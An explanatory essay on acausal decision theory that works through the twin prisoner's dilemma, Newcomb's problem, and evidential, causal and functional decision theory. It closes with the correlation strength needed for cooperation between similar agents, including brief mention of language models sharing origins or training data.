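# Acausal decision theory: reasoning about agents one cannot causally affect

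## What it means to reason about agents one cannot affect

Acausal decision theory is the study of choices whose outcome depends on agents the chooser cannot affect. Such an agent may be too far away for any signal to reach, a program that finished running yesterday, or someone who might have existed but never did. Some philosophers and decision theorists think a chooser should take such an agent into account when the two reason alike or when one predicts the other, although the commonsense approach is to ignore agents one cannot affect. They call the link between the two choices *acausal*, meaning that it matters to the decision although neither choice causes the other. Whether such a link should matter is still disputed, more than fifty years after the problem first appeared in print.

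Decision theorists usually rank acts by expected utility, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if one performs the act, then adding up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he thinks the effort would be wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the fact that studying makes him more likely to pass. Suppose that passing has a value of 10, the effort of studying has a value of −1, and studying raises the chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.9. Then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, compared with 4 for not studying. In this example, studying causes the higher chance of passing. The hard cases are those in which a good outcome is more likely given the act, but the act does nothing to cause it.

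### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Two agents sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each cares only about its own payoff, and both know that they reason in the same way. Each cell of the table lists one's own payoff first and the other agent's second.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **One cooperates** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
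| **One defects** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. If both cooperate, each gains 1, but an agent that cooperates alone loses 1.

The case for defecting is that it yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does. It yields 2 rather than 1 if the other cooperates, and 0 rather than −1 if the other defects, so game theorists say that it *dominates*. But the twins reason alike, so if one accepts this argument, the other will too, and both will get 0. The case for cooperating is that agents who reason alike are very unlikely to choose differently, and exact copies in identical rooms cannot, which leaves 1 each if both cooperate or 0 each if both defect.

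Many people think this second argument sounds like a belief in telepathy, and Hofstadter (1985) answered them in *Metamagical Themas* with an example from long division. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 will both write 39, though neither influences the other. If the girl first gets 49 and then corrects it, she changes her mind about what other children have written, but she does not imagine that their answers change with hers. Both sides of the debate can accept this. They disagree about whether what one's choice *reveals* about the other agent is a reason for making it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry takes the view that it is not, because although cooperating is a good sign that one's twin has cooperated, a rational agent should aim at good results rather than signs of them.

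### Newcomb's problem

The same conflict between arguments became famous through a different thought experiment. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that the person would take only that box.

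If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. But the money is already in the box or it is not, and in either case taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Many readers wrote in when the puzzle appeared in *Scientific American*, and Gardner's 1974 sequel, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, gave a count of the first 148 letters. Eighty-nine readers favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Most of the others thought the set-up impossible, though five proposed ways of cheating. Isaac Asimov wanted to take both boxes as a vote for free will.

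In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. In his version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave a visible $1,000, and receives a further $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* leaves the thousand. These payoffs make an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with taking the thousand as defection. Like Newcomb's chooser, each prisoner can take a sure thousand and may also receive a million, which nothing the prisoner does now can affect. The only difference is that the million depends on the other prisoner's choice instead of a prediction. Lewis argues that this difference doesn't matter. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. Nobody has to believe the prediction either, because a process that *could* support one is enough. The best such process is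 to put a replica of the chooser in the same situation and watch what it does, and the most readily available replica is another person facing the same choice, such as the other prisoner.

The smaller payoffs in the table have the same structure. If the transparent box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 2 only when one's twin leaves the twin's own 1 alone, then subtracting 1 from every result gives exactly the four payoffs in the table.

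Even a poor replica is enough to create the problem. Let *q* be the probability that the replica and the chooser decide alike, whichever choice the chooser makes. Leaving the thousand then has an expected payoff of *q* × $1,000,000, and taking it has one of (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Leaving it has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. If the million were smaller relative to the thousand, *q* would have to be higher. Because the threshold is so low, Lewis thought Newcomb's problem could not be dismissed as science fiction. Prisoner's dilemmas between people who are somewhat alike are, he wrote, "deplorably common in real life". He still recommended taking the thousand, and defecting, however alike the prisoners are. The equivalence of the two problems does not settle which choice is right, but it makes it awkward to take one box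 from a reliable predictor and then defect against an equally reliable twin.

### Who is out of reach

Distance is the simplest barrier to influence. Nothing travels faster than light, so we cannot affect a civilisation in a galaxy so remote that light leaving Earth today will never reach it. If its light can never reach us, it cannot affect us either. Distance in time also prevents us from affecting the dead, although what they did can still affect the living.

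A simulated agent may be very close by. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher (2009) has Newcomb's predictor take a detailed snapshot of the chooser and run it on a computer faster than real time. By the time the real chooser reaches for a box, the simulated one has already done so and the program has stopped. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the chooser as having a "twin" inside the predictor's mind. They compare the pair to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, perhaps of different makes, which give the same answer to the same sum as long as both work properly.

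Other agents are merely hypothetical, like the person one would have been had a coin landed tails. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) works through one such case, counterfactual mugging, in which an agent must decide whether to hand over $100 for a reward it could have received only if the coin had landed the other way. A less extreme case is an agent who may or may not exist. This case arises in *acausal trade*, where two agents who are out of contact each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. According to the entry on acausal trade on the forum LessWrong, a trader may have to estimate from general considerations how probable it is that a suitable partner exists.

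Most cooperation between self-interested strangers is causal. A shopkeeper who deals honestly to protect a reputation causes customers to come back. In a repeated game, cooperating today can cause the other player to cooperate tomorrow, because that player sees it and responds. Contracts attach a penalty to a breach, and signals give the other side information before it acts. In each case one agent's choice affects the other's, and an acausal argument cannot rely on any such effect. (Twins may still share a cause in their past, such as the machine that copied them.) In 1983 Hofstadter wrote to twenty friends and invited them to play a prisoner's dilemma for real money. He allowed one round, forbade them to consult one another, and told them not to count on meeting later to share the winnings. One of them, Robert Axelrod, had shown in his own research how well cooperative strategies do when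 the game repeats, but he saw no reason to cooperate in a single round and defected.

### Where the idea came from

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, which he later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick's 1969 article on the problem set off what the *Journal of Philosophy* called "Newcombmania". The article also described a prisoner's dilemma between twins, and within a decade Lawrence Davis had argued in print that prisoners who are enough alike should cooperate.

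Hofstadter named that idea *superrationality* in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column. Players are superrational if each counts on the others to be rational, and to count on everyone else in the same way, without end. Such players see that they will all reach the same conclusion, so each picks what is best if all choose the same. They may still end up acting differently, because the
 choice they share can be to randomize. In one of Hofstadter's games, a trillionaire invites twenty players, who cannot communicate, to claim a prize of $1 billion by telegram. A single claimant gets the money, but if two or more telegrams arrive, or none, nobody gets anything, so the players all lose if they all claim or all hold back. The superrational answer is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send the telegram only if one particular face comes up. Exactly one telegram then goes out about 38 percent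 of the time, which gives each player a chance of nearly 2 percent. A player whose roll fails will be tempted to send the telegram anyway, but Hofstadter replies that someone who would do that never really decided to follow the die.

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. If everyone had cooperated, each would have made $57. Even the cooperators mostly had reasons other than Hofstadter's. One had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. Hofstadter had chosen bright people and told them they were all about equally bright, but this did not make them reason alike, and it gave them little reason to believe that they would.

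In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagines a symmetrical, deterministic universe in which a man touches what looks like a mirror and feels the flesh of his double. The man can ensure that a bird on the double's side dies by throwing a stone on his own side, because the double will throw one too. He does not cause that bird's death, since the double's stone kills it. Leslie called this relation "quasi-causation" and thought it as good a basis for action as ordinary causation, even when the replica is imperfect.

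Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) developed a similar idea into a general account of choice, in which one can sensibly act for the sake of something that one's act does not cause. In the 2009 talk, Drescher applied this account to the prisoner's dilemma, but only for players who are perfectly rational and know this about each other. Drescher said it was an open question whether a weaker link between ordinary, muddled reasoners would still justify cooperating.

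By the time Drescher gave that talk, the discussion had moved to LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had mentioned an unpublished "timeless" decision theory there, and Dai, who doubted it would appear soon, wrote up an alternative in August 2009. Dai treated an agent as a program and also counted what happens wherever else that program runs as a consequence of its output. The proposal became known as updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy (a plan for every situation it might face) that looked best before any evidence came in. Within days, Yudkowsky (2009) posted a summary of timeless decision theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. According to its one-sentence version, an agent should choose as though it controlled the output of an abstract computation. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in 2017, belongs to the same family.

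Up to this point, the other agent had usually been a predictor or a fellow player in a contrived game. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied the argument to the real universe. If the universe is vast enough, it probably contains many beings who think about such problems much as we do but want different things. Serving their values a little would then be evidence that they serve ours. This proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds.

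### What an acausal argument has to supply

These thought experiments give no advice until one chooses a decision rule, because a rule that counts only what an act causes will recommend defecting against any twin. If the rule also counts the link between the two agents' choices, one still has to judge how strong that link is. Exact copies are rare, and fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected, so one shouldn't assume that clever people reason alike. Where the link depends on prediction, it matters who can predict whom; according to the LessWrong entry, acausal trade fails unless both parties are good enough at predicting each other. Each side must also be able to do something the other values, and must gain enough from the exchange to justify what it gives up. Finally, a favour done in a distant galaxy, or long after one's death, is a reward only to someone who cares what happens there or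 then, so one also has to decide how much remote outcomes count.

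## How decision theories treat a choice correlated with another's

Expected utility weighs each outcome by its probability if one performs the act, and decision theorists disagree about how to interpret that "if". Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent ranks acts by how good it expects the world to be, given that it performs them. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it ranks acts by how good it expects their effects to be. Under functional decision theory (FDT), it asks which output of its decision procedure would be best, counting every place where that procedure runs or someone predicts its output.

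Let *a* be an act, *o* a possible outcome and U(*o*) the value of that outcome, and let Σ mean "add up over all the outcomes". The expected utility of *a* is then:

- EDT: Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)
- CDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)
- FDT: Σ P(*o* | do(*F* = *a*)) × U(*o*)

The upright bar means "given". An evidential agent imagines learning that it will do *a* and updates any belief this news bears on, including beliefs about the past and about distant strangers. It holds fixed only what it already knows. The operator "do" comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models and means that something outside the model sets the act. A causal agent recalculates only what the act would affect and holds everything else fixed, including its twin's choice and the contents of the boxes. In the last formula, *F* is the output of the agent's decision procedure. A functional agent imagines a different output,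 changes whatever depends on it (such as a twin's choice, or a prediction based on a model of the agent), and holds the rest fixed.

Causal decision theory has several formulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis using the probability of the statement "if I did this, that would happen". Lewis's 1981 version averages over *dependency hypotheses*, each of which is a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend on what it does now. The agent weights the hypotheses by how probable they are before it chooses, so an act is not rated higher for being evidence that a favorable hypothesis is true. These versions give the same advice in Newcomb's problem.

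### The three rules at work

In the twin prisoner's dilemma with exact copies, let *p* be the probability, before the agent chooses, that its twin cooperates. A causal agent holds *p* fixed whichever option it considers, so it values cooperating at *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−1) = 2*p* − 1 and defecting at *p* × 2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 2*p*. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of *p*. An evidential agent treats its own choice as conclusive evidence of its twin's, so it values cooperating at 1 and defecting at 0. A functional agent assigns the same two values because its twin runs the same decision procedure. When it imagines that procedure producing "defect", it imagines both of them defecting.

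In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be the predictor's accuracy, and let *p* now be the probability that the opaque box is full.

| | Opaque box only | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EDT** | *q* × $1,000,000 | (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | One box if *q* is above 0.5005 |
| **CDT** | *p* × $1,000,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| **FDT**, if the predictor models the agent's procedure | *q* × $1,000,000 | (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | One box if *q* is above 0.5005 |

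Setting the two evidential payoffs equal gives 2,000,000 × *q* = 1,001,000, so *q* is 0.5005, the same figure as for Lewis's prisoner and replica. In general, the break-even point is one half plus half the ratio of the small prize to the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the predictor would have to be right more than 55 percent of the time for an evidential agent to prefer taking one box. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. With the original prizes, an evidential agent would still take one, because its expected payoff would be $199,000 higher.

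The condition in the FDT row matters when a predictor is accurate only because people with a certain gene tend to take one box. A functional agent wouldn't treat that correlation as a reason to take one box, since its genes don't depend on what its procedure outputs. An evidential agent would, as long as it didn't know whether it had the gene.

### Dominance and the missing millions

Causal theorists argue from dominance, but they have to restrict the argument, or it would also excuse the student who didn't study. They accept it only when the agent can't influence the relevant facts, as with the twin's choice and the predictor's past action. Nozick illustrated the point with a friend behind the opaque box who can see whether it holds the million. The friend can't speak, but the chooser knows that in either case the friend hopes the chooser will take both boxes.

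One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so clever. Gibbard and Harper discussed this challenge in the 1970s, and Lewis took it up in his 1981 article "Why Ain'cha Rich?". Lewis accepted that one-boxers typically leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000, but he denied that the two-boxers ever had the chance to take a million. The boxes held only $1,000 when two-boxers chose, and they took all of it, while the one-boxers could have taken $1,001,000 and left $1,000 behind. On this view, the predictor rewards people it expects to choose irrationally, so their wealth is not evidence that they chose well.

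Yudkowsky and Soares think Newcomb's problem isn't rigged in favour of a bad decision rule, because the predictor rewards people who predictably take one box, whatever their reasoning. They agree that a problem can be rigged this way. For example, a predictor could reward people who always choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would adopt alphabetical decision theory as a result.

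This doesn't fully answer Lewis, because a person already facing the boxes can't change what the predictor expected. Causal theorists readily accept that someone who hears about the game before the predictor makes its prediction should sign a binding promise to take one box, since signing makes the million much more likely to appear. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry accordingly allows that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational. Some causal theorists are comfortable with this, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it counts heavily against a theory if its followers would want to stop following it before the problem begins.

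They also deny that dominance independently supports CDT. The argument that taking two boxes dominates holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, which is already how a causal agent evaluates its options. If the prediction instead varies with the output of the agent's procedure, taking one box does better. They are right that the formal argument assumes what it is meant to support. Nozick's silent friend is harder to dismiss, because one can see what the friend wants without holding any theory of rational choice.

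### Bets that a causal agent loses

The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, has an example with no predictor in it at all. Suppose that the laws of nature are deterministic, so that the state of the world long ago settled everything that happens now, and that the agent knows this. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. The agent must take one of two bets, with these payoffs in dollars:

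| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +10 | −1 |
| **Bet 2** | +1 | −10 |

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false, and nobody can now affect the distant past, so a causal agent takes Bet 1. The agent can work out in advance that this choice will lose it a dollar, because if it takes Bet 1, the past did not cause it to take Bet 2, and P is false. It can also work out that taking Bet 2 would win it a dollar, since P would then be true.

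Lewis's reply is much less convincing here. Nobody has examined the agent and decided to reward irrational people, and everyone who faces the problem gets the same two bets on the same terms. A causal theorist can object that, given determinism, two of the four outcomes are impossible, and that a dominance argument shouldn't rely on impossible outcomes. But the theorist must then explain why the argument may rely on them in Newcomb's problem when the predictor is certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry, following Howard Sobel, holds that taking both boxes is still the rational choice in that case. A causal theorist who agrees has to distinguish impossible outcomes from those that are possible but won't happen.

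*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, with new counterexamples to both older theories. Its title refers to a story from Gibbard and Harper, in which a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay, or flee to Aleppo for $1,000, and Death has already predicted perfectly where he will be. He values survival at $1,000,000. If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus, so by causal reasoning he should flee. Once he expects to flee, he should stay by the same reasoning.

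James Joyce, a causal theorist, has proposed that such a man can stop wavering by becoming uncertain enough about his own choice that both cities look equally good, which here means a 50.05 percent chance of staying. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. He has a 50 percent chance of surviving if he lets the coin decide, and is certain to die otherwise. But he evaluates each city as though Death's location were independent of his choice, so each already looks worth $499,500 to him, and he turns the coin down because it seems to add nothing.

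### Smoking, and a letter about termites

EDT has counterexamples of its own, and the best known is the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, but smoking does not cause cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer far more often than other people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99 percent of people with the lesion get cancer and 1 percent of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Almost everyone thinks the agent should smoke, because not smoking wouldn't remove the lesion.

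Suppose that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. The agent's expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 given that it refrains, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 given that it smokes. These are the same numbers as in Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, so an evidential agent who takes one box there should apparently refrain here. Lewis called this reasoning "managing the news". A functional agent can take one box and still smoke, because the predictor models its decision procedure and the lesion doesn't.

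Evidential theorists usually answer with the *tickle defence*, which Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, the agent can notice the craving before deciding. Suppose a person with the craving has a 90 percent chance of having the lesion, whether or not they go on to smoke. The chance of cancer is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892 either way. Refraining is worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000, so the evidential agent smokes. Knowledge of the craving *screens off* the act from the disease, meaning that once the agent knows about the craving, the act gives no further information about the disease.

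The defence can also undermine the evidential case for cooperating with a twin. Eells thought that if a rational agent knew its own beliefs and desires, its choice in Newcomb's problem would give it no further evidence about the prediction, so it would take both boxes. This would rescue EDT from the smoking lesion, but by making it agree with CDT, which recommends defecting against a twin. Ahmed replies that twins may share a way of deliberating as well as their desires. An agent can know everything about its own inclinations and still not know how its deliberation will end until it decides, so the decision remains evidence about the twin.

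Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem against EDT, but they end up recommending that philosophers abandon the problem. If everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking would not correlate with the lesion. For the correlation to exist, the agent would have to live among people who use a different decision procedure without knowing that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a problem called XOR blackmail, in which self-knowledge doesn't help.

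A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay on receiving it, or there are termites and the homeowner will not pay. A homeowner who receives the letter and pays has no termites and loses $1,000, while one who receives it and refuses has termites and loses $1,000,000. An evidential agent therefore pays, even if it knows its own motives perfectly.

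Yet paying has no effect on termites. If 1 percent of houses have them, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, $10,000 in termite damage plus $990 in payments. People who would refuse lose only the $10,000. Causal and functional agents both refuse. The example also undermines evidential theorists' question about riches, because which group is richer depends on whether one starts counting before or after the letter arrives. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay are $999,000 better off than those who refuse. An evidential agent can avoid the extra loss by choosing a policy before any letter comes, which is close to what updateless decision theory requires.

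### What a functional agent has to imagine

FDT gives the answers its inventors want in all these cases, but it needs two things that nobody has fully supplied. The first is an account of what "if my procedure output something else" means. Given the same input, a fixed procedure must produce the same output as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 must equal 7336. To evaluate an act it will not choose, an FDT agent has to work out what would be true if a piece of mathematics had come out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. The second thing FDT needs is a diagram of what depends on what, including which facts in the world depend on the output of a piece of logic. Their formula works only if someone provides this diagram, and they have no general method for drawing one.

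One proposal is for the agent to ask what would happen if it used a different procedure, which is at least possible. This doesn't help, because the predictor has modelled the procedure the agent really uses. To get the right answer, the agent must imagine the predictor treating the old procedure as though it behaved like the new one, so the original problem remains.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people reason this way all the time. Mathematicians work out what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though its falsity may be impossible, and ordinary people can think about how someone would have predicted them had they been different. A functional agent needs only a narrow version of this skill. The comparison with mathematicians helps when an agent is still deliberating and doesn't yet know what it will output. But Yudkowsky and Soares also want an agent that is nearly certain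 it will take one box to keep imagining the alternative correctly, which is more like asking what would follow if a proved theorem were false.

FDT also requires a fact about which physical processes run the same procedure. MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, argues that there is often no such fact. His example is a foreign calculator that works like an ordinary one, except that it shows a minus sign when the ordinary one doesn't and omits it when the ordinary one does. The two machines compute different things if the sign has its usual meaning in that country, but the same thing in different notation if it has the opposite meaning. The machines' internal workings don't determine which interpretation is right, so whether an agent and its predictor share a procedure may depend on how one describes them.

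Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are. They require only that the predictor's model reliably match the agent, and they allow the connection to weaken gradually as the model gets worse. This is enough for an exact copy or a detailed simulation. It helps much less with a stranger who reasons somewhat similarly, because it doesn't specify how much the stranger's choice should change when an agent imagines its own procedure giving a different output.

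MacAskill also objects that an agent following FDT can knowingly choose a disastrous outcome. In his example, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right. An agent following FDT takes Left because a procedure that outputs "Left" on reading such a note will almost never encounter a bomb and will almost always save $100. MacAskill thinks that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the better one.

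In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018), who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, describes a case about having children. Someone knows that having a child would make them miserable, but believes that their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, this person would probably not exist. They would rather exist in misery than not at all, so FDT recommends having the child.

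Defenders accept the verdict about the bomb and deny that it is absurd. With odds of one in a trillion trillion, an agent disposed to take Left does better on average unless its life is worth more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. The two sides disagree about whether that average still matters to someone who is looking at the bomb, and more arithmetic won't settle that question. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what it does in the problem at hand, but they admit that they cannot define fairness precisely. For example, a game that punishes whatever choice a functional agent would make seems to depend only on behaviour, yet a functional agent always loses it.

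### Realistic predictors and structural equations

Many of these examples need a predictor that nobody could build. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes one that someone could build with enough money and a willingness to deceive people. It sorts people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. To learn how often each group takes one box, the builder first runs the game on people he has tricked into believing that the predictions are already good. Suppose that 80 percent of the population belongs to a group in which 5 percent take one box, and the rest to a group in which 55 percent do. By making some predictions at random, the predictor can be right 77 percent of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is far above 50.05 percent, so EDT and CDT conflict in a situation that could really occur.

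An evidential agent who knows their own group and how the predictor treats it learns nothing more about the box from their own choice, so they take both boxes. Neal argues that people without this knowledge should take both too, using a series of cases that begins with the smoking lesion.

In an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, the predictor treats everyone alike and fills everyone's opaque box if most people take one box. The chooser knows that either 80 percent or 20 percent of people take one box, but not which. An evidential agent who thinks they are typical treats their own choice as a sign of what the majority does, and so takes one box. Yet whatever the majority does, every two-boxer leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, so the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer doesn't apply. Neal sees the ordinary prisoner's dilemma in the same way. If players are paired at random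 from a single population, those who cooperate end up poorer on average than those who defect.

Neal then returns to individual predictions and imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians. The predictor might be using church membership, library loans or bowling scores, any of which might be connected with how people reason about boxes. Neal thinks that a chooser who knew exactly which influences were at work would take both boxes, just as they would smoke. Since this holds for every possible set of influences, they should also take both without knowing which set is the real one.

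Ahmed rejects this last step. The choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box before the chooser learns of the influences, but not afterwards, so he holds that these are different problems and may have different answers. This reply is consistent, but it commits evidential agents to avoiding information. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent about to see inside the opaque box would pay for a blindfold, because it would take both boxes after looking and so expects a good predictor to have left the opaque box empty.

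Neal makes an exception for predictors who are almost never wrong. They would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and a chooser who may be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box.

Much of the dispute is about which theory does better. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers rarely define "better" and measures a theory by the average payoff if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow it, for instance through education. To calculate this average, Sjölander writes each problem as structural equations, which state what causes each variable. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether people's decision theory affects the prediction.

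Suppose everyone has accurate beliefs about the population, and the predictor is good enough for evidential agents to take one box. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-box prediction rises if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. The switch to CDT gains each agent $1,000 and costs Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and sex, the switch doesn't change its predictions, and causal agents finish $1,000 ahead. If it reads brain activity and detects the switch every time, evidential agents finish $999,000 ahead. A causal theorist can accept these results, because the comparison concerns which theory people should hold before the predictor examines them, and causal theorists already recommend preparing for the examination.

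### Which rules allow acausal reasoning

An agent that follows causal decision theory gives no weight to the fact that a twin or a distant stranger reasons as it does. It will bind itself in advance if doing so affects what others predict, and it may take one box in Newcomb's problem if it could be the predictor's simulation, but in both cases it does so because of what its choice would cause.

An agent using evidential decision theory can count any correlation with its choice that remains given everything it knows, including its own motives. Whatever its choice is correlated with need not run the same decision procedure, or even be an agent, which is why the termites in XOR Blackmail and the lesion in the Smoking Lesion problem are difficult cases for the theory. An agent using functional decision theory counts another agent's choice only if that choice depends on a procedure they share.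 This rule excludes the termites, but it gives the agent no method for deciding whether a stranger's choice depends on that procedure.

Evidential and functional agents both cooperate with an exact copy. If the other party is only somewhat similar, an evidential agent at least knows what to estimate: how much more likely the other is to cooperate if the agent itself cooperates.

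## How strongly two agents' choices must be correlated

Suppose that cooperating costs an agent *c* and gives the other agent *b*, and that the other agent faces the same choice. An evidential agent that cooperates pays *c* and expects to receive *b* × P(other cooperates | I cooperate). If it defects, it pays nothing and expects to receive *b* × P(other cooperates | I defect). Cooperating is therefore better when:

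P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect) > *c*/*b*

The left-hand side is the *correlation strength*, which is how much more likely the other agent is to cooperate if one cooperates than if one defects. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2, so the correlation strength must exceed 1/2.

If the other agent matches one's own choice with probability *q*, whichever choice that is, the correlation strength is *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, *q* must therefore be above 0.75. Newcomb's problem follows the same rule, but its *c*/*b* is only 0.001, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss was enough there. Because its prizes are so unequal, Newcomb's problem makes acausal reasoning look easier to justify than it usually is.

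### Copies, near copies and strangers

The table shows the rule applied to three kinds of partner. The figures for an exact copy follow from the definition of a copy, and those for the other two are illustrative.

| Partner | Chance it cooperates if one cooperates | Chance it cooperates if one defects | Correlation strength | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
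| **Near copy** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| **Stranger** | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An evidential agent cooperates with the near copy and defects against the stranger. It would cooperate with the stranger too if the benefit were more than ten times the cost.

A partner's general tendency to cooperate doesn't make the correlation stronger. If a stranger cooperates 95 percent of the time when one cooperates and 90 percent when one defects, the correlation strength is only the difference, 0.05. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 and defecting 1.8.

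The rule also assumes that an agent loses the same amount by cooperating whatever the other agent does. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of 3 rather than 2. If the two probabilities are 1 and 0.45, defecting is better, by 1.35 to 1. If they are 0.6 and 0.05, cooperating is better, by 0.2 to 0.15. The correlation strength is 0.55 in both cases, so an agent in such a game needs to know both probabilities, not just their difference.

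One way to estimate the strength of the correlation is to estimate the probability *s* that the other agent uses the same decision procedure. Treutlein (2023) suggests representing partial similarity this way in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Suppose that an agent with a different procedure cooperates with probability *r* whatever one does. The other agent then cooperates with probability *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r* if one cooperates, and (1 − *s*) × *r* if one defects. The difference is *s*, whatever the value of *r*. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, one should cooperate if *s* is more than 50 percent.

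### Where the correlation comes from

Some agents are alike because they have the same origin. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of AI systems built from one base model and organisms that share genes. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models from different companies may also behave alike because their training data overlap.

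A shared past can have a similar effect. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the police separate two criminals who have worked together for years. *Dependency Equilibria*, a game theory paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, notes that the pair had plenty of time to form connected beliefs about each other and need not give these up when separated. The same could be true of siblings or two students of the same teacher.

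Agents with no common origin can still arrive at the same reasoning independently, like Hofstadter's two schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13. Treutlein describes this as a logical dependence, which may need no common cause. Civilisations that developed separately can be correlated only in this way. But competent children agree on long division because it has one right answer. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether to cooperate with a twin, so two competent strangers might well reach different conclusions about that.

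Two agents' choices can be correlated in one decision and not in another, whatever the source of the correlation. One of Hofstadter's friends chose by flipping a coin, so he could infer nothing from the result about what the others would do. He could have inferred nothing about an exact copy of himself either, if the copy flipped its own coin. Two agents with little in common can still be strongly correlated in a decision if they both settle it by the same argument. In an experiment that Kundu and colleagues cite, language models' cooperation depended on whether they expected the other agent to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model.

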